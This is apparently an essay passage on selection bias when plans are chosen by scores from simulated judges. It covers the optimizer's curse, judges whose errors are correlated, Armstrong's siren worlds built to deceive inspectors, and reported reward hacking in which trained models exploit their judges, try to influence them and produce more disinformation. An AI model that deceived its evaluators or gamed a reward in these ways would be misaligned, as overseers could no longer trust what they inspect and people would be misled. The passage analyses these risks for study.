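true lead = lead in score × var(true values) / (var(true values) + var(errors))

= 17.7 × 25 / (25 + 25) = 8.9

The highest-scoring version is probably good, but the judge probably also overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favors overestimates.

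*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the size of the problem depends on the comparison. A judge who made no errors would have picked a version 12.5 points above average, so the council loses about 3.7 points by picking the wrong one. Its forecast for the version it picked is 8.9 points too high. Halving every score corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because the order stays the same.

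The correction can change the choice when the judge is more reliable about some plans than others. Suppose a toll much like those in other cities scores 10 points above average, with an error standard deviation of 3. An auction of driving permits, which no city has tried, scores 14 points above average, with an error standard deviation of 10. After the correction, the toll's expected lead over the average is 7.4 points (10 × 25/34) and the auction's is 2.8 (14 × 25/125), so the council should prefer the toll despite its lower score. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which uses what is known about plans in general to discount surprising scores.

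Repeated revision makes the forecast problem worse. An analyst might change the plan, keep the change if the same simulated residents like it better, and repeat this for 20 rounds. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this procedure with models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. When they used the same 16 test items to choose rewrites in every round, the final score exceeded the accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In separate runs, they checked every candidate on 600 other items and found that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

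More cautious rules for accepting a change produced no better final instructions than keeping every apparent improvement. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used in the selection did remove the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These scores are shares of tasks solved, not people's ratings, but the same statistics apply. After choosing a toll, the council should put it to residents whose answers it didn't use to make the choice.

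### A thousand judges with the same bias

If 1,000 judges made independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, their average would be off by only about 0.16 points. But simulated residents from one model share its errors, such as overrating night buses, so averaging their scores loses much of that benefit.

The loss depends on r, the correlation between two judges' errors about the same plan. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

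effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

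Juries made from copies of one model can be far less informative. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The table applies correlations like these to the 100 versions of the toll.

| Judges | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 with a correlation of 0.95 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
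| Nine with a correlation of 0.39 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 with independent errors | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Nine different models would help the council more than 1,000 copies of one. But the correlations come from tasks with right answers, and nobody has measured them for tolls. Personas might lower the correlations by making simulated residents disagree, but that only helps if they disagree the way real people do. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites a test in which a panel of ten personas ranked news headlines worse than one prompt for a generic reader.

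A fresh sample of simulated residents can show that a score was high by luck, but if they come from the same model, they will share the old residents' bias toward the night bus. The analyst needs real residents to detect that bias, just as she needed them to correct the model's average.

### Futures built to pass inspection

In the calculations so far, searching through more plans always helped. The best of 1,000 would truly be about 11.5 points above average, compared with 8.9 for the best of 100. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a search through enough possible futures would instead find terrible ones.

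He begins with a malicious superintelligent AI that can only choose which futures people inspect. It would offer what he calls a siren world, one that is irresistible to the inspectors and horrible wherever they don't look. The argument doesn't depend on the AI, because if such a world is possible, an exhaustive search through possible worlds will find it even if no one designed it.

A marketing world is the world that does best under inspection, because everything in it is devoted to seeming good. It need not hide anything horrible. Its people might spend all day saying they are happy in case an inspector is listening, which people who are actually happy don't do. A stricter inspection doesn't remove the problem, because the search will then find whatever world passes that inspection.

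One objection is that a siren world should be harder to build than a good one, since it needs both its horrors and the machinery to hide them. Good worlds might then be far more common than siren worlds. Armstrong asks readers to imagine two superintelligent AIs competing for the highest score. One looks after independent, happy people, and the other controls puppets that can display any feeling on demand. He expects the AI with the puppets to win, whatever the inspectors measure.

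A reader also objected, asking why the top-scoring world should be worse than any other acceptable one. If scores were unrelated to quality among acceptable worlds, the winner would be average. Since people design scores to track quality, it should be better than average. The reader is right about errors like those in the toll example. Armstrong's conclusion also depends on the assumption that deception raises scores more than quality does at the very top of the scale.

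Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is a fake, with a score 40 points above average but a true value 30 points below it. All other plans behave as before.

| Plans searched | Chance that a fake wins | Winner's average true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −14.0 |

More searching helps at first and then becomes disastrous, so Armstrong's main remedy is to search less. For example, he suggests considering only the futures that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33 million futures, which he thinks is few enough to make a siren world unlikely. It would be far too many at the table's rate of one siren world in 10,000, but he assumes they are vastly rarer than that. We can't calculate a safe number of futures because we don't know how rare siren worlds are.

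These futures are realistic, which may matter more. People pursuing their own interests would have helped to shape them, and that is a reason, independent of the inspectors' scores, to expect them to be tolerable. Armstrong also requires that none of the 25 decisions switch on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

His other remedy is to accept a future that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A reader proposed taking the first one that passes. In the invented example, the analyst could go through the plans in random order and accept the first that scores at least 10 points above average. She would look at about 13 plans, and her chance of accepting a fake would be about 0.13%, even if millions more plans were available. The accepted plan would truly be about 6.6 points above average. That is a smaller gain than from choosing the best of 100, but the risk is much lower.

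This rule also produces scores that are too high. The accepted plan's score would average 13.2, twice its true lead. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this as a general result of choosing an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. The rule also protects less well against fakes as the standard rises. If the analyst held out for 25 points above average, about one in three of the plans she accepted would be a fake. The plans must also be shown in random order, because an AI that chose which plan to show first could start with a fake.

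The chain of delegates is also vulnerable to Armstrong's argument, and an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano helped inspire it. Each delegate picks a favourite from all the futures the AI considers, and that search may be very large. Honest answers to factual questions would reveal the puppets but not a subtle influence on people's values, so the chain would have to rely on averaging over similar futures to catch that influence.

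### What happens when AI learns to please simulated raters

No one can search through whole worlds, but developers do train models against simulated raters, and some of Armstrong's predictions hold on this smaller scale. Several examples come from training models to write like real people, with another model as the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to get high scores from a small Qwen judge by writing very long replies, asking needless questions and repeating text word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, apparently so that one of them would fit. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training, so an outside judge can expose some of the weaknesses a model has learned to exploit in its training judge.

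Strict marking creates other problems. *OdysSim* (2026) describes judges that deducted points for mistakes, which taught a model to give replies such as "I'm fine", with almost nothing to mark down. An AI that writes toll plans could likewise learn to leave out the price. About 20% to 25% of the project's outputs also contained attempts to influence the judge. The developers then added a detector and a penalty, which brought the detected rate close to zero, though that rate excludes any attempts the detector missed.

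*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model only up to a "good enough" score. A judge compares the model's reply with a real person's and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the model's reply is to be the human one. The reward stops rising at 5, because a reply that seems much more human than the real person's probably exploits a weakness in the judge.

Headline experiments can show whether a simulated judge's choices match those of real readers. Jung and An used experiments in which the news site Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. They took 2,892 pairs with clearly different click rates and asked models to choose which headline to click. Qwen3-8B picked the more successful headline 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 72.1% of the time. Qwen also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which in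 fact reduced clicks, so a writer who relied on its choices would publish more and more questions and lose readers.

The same small model reached 86.5% after Jung and An trained it on earlier click records. This is a large improvement in predicting behaviour, but people also click on headlines they later resent. A search guided by the trained model would find what people click on, whether or not they are glad they did.

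In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the most direct test of optimising text for simulated people. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 personas, chose between pairs of texts and explained its choices. El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning texts and, in one version, on the personas' comments as well. Another model checked the texts for problems. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with comments.

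| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

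Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model made up the detail that a watch case was silicone. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% rise that El and Zou report amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Llama's posts became more accurate, so training on an audience's approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

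El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, and the simulated customers had preferred it in 55.9%, so the simulation gap was almost zero. Real readers could not have exposed the extra false claims, because they, like the simulated customers, could not check the pitches against the products. The model that looked for those claims found them only because it also had the original product descriptions.
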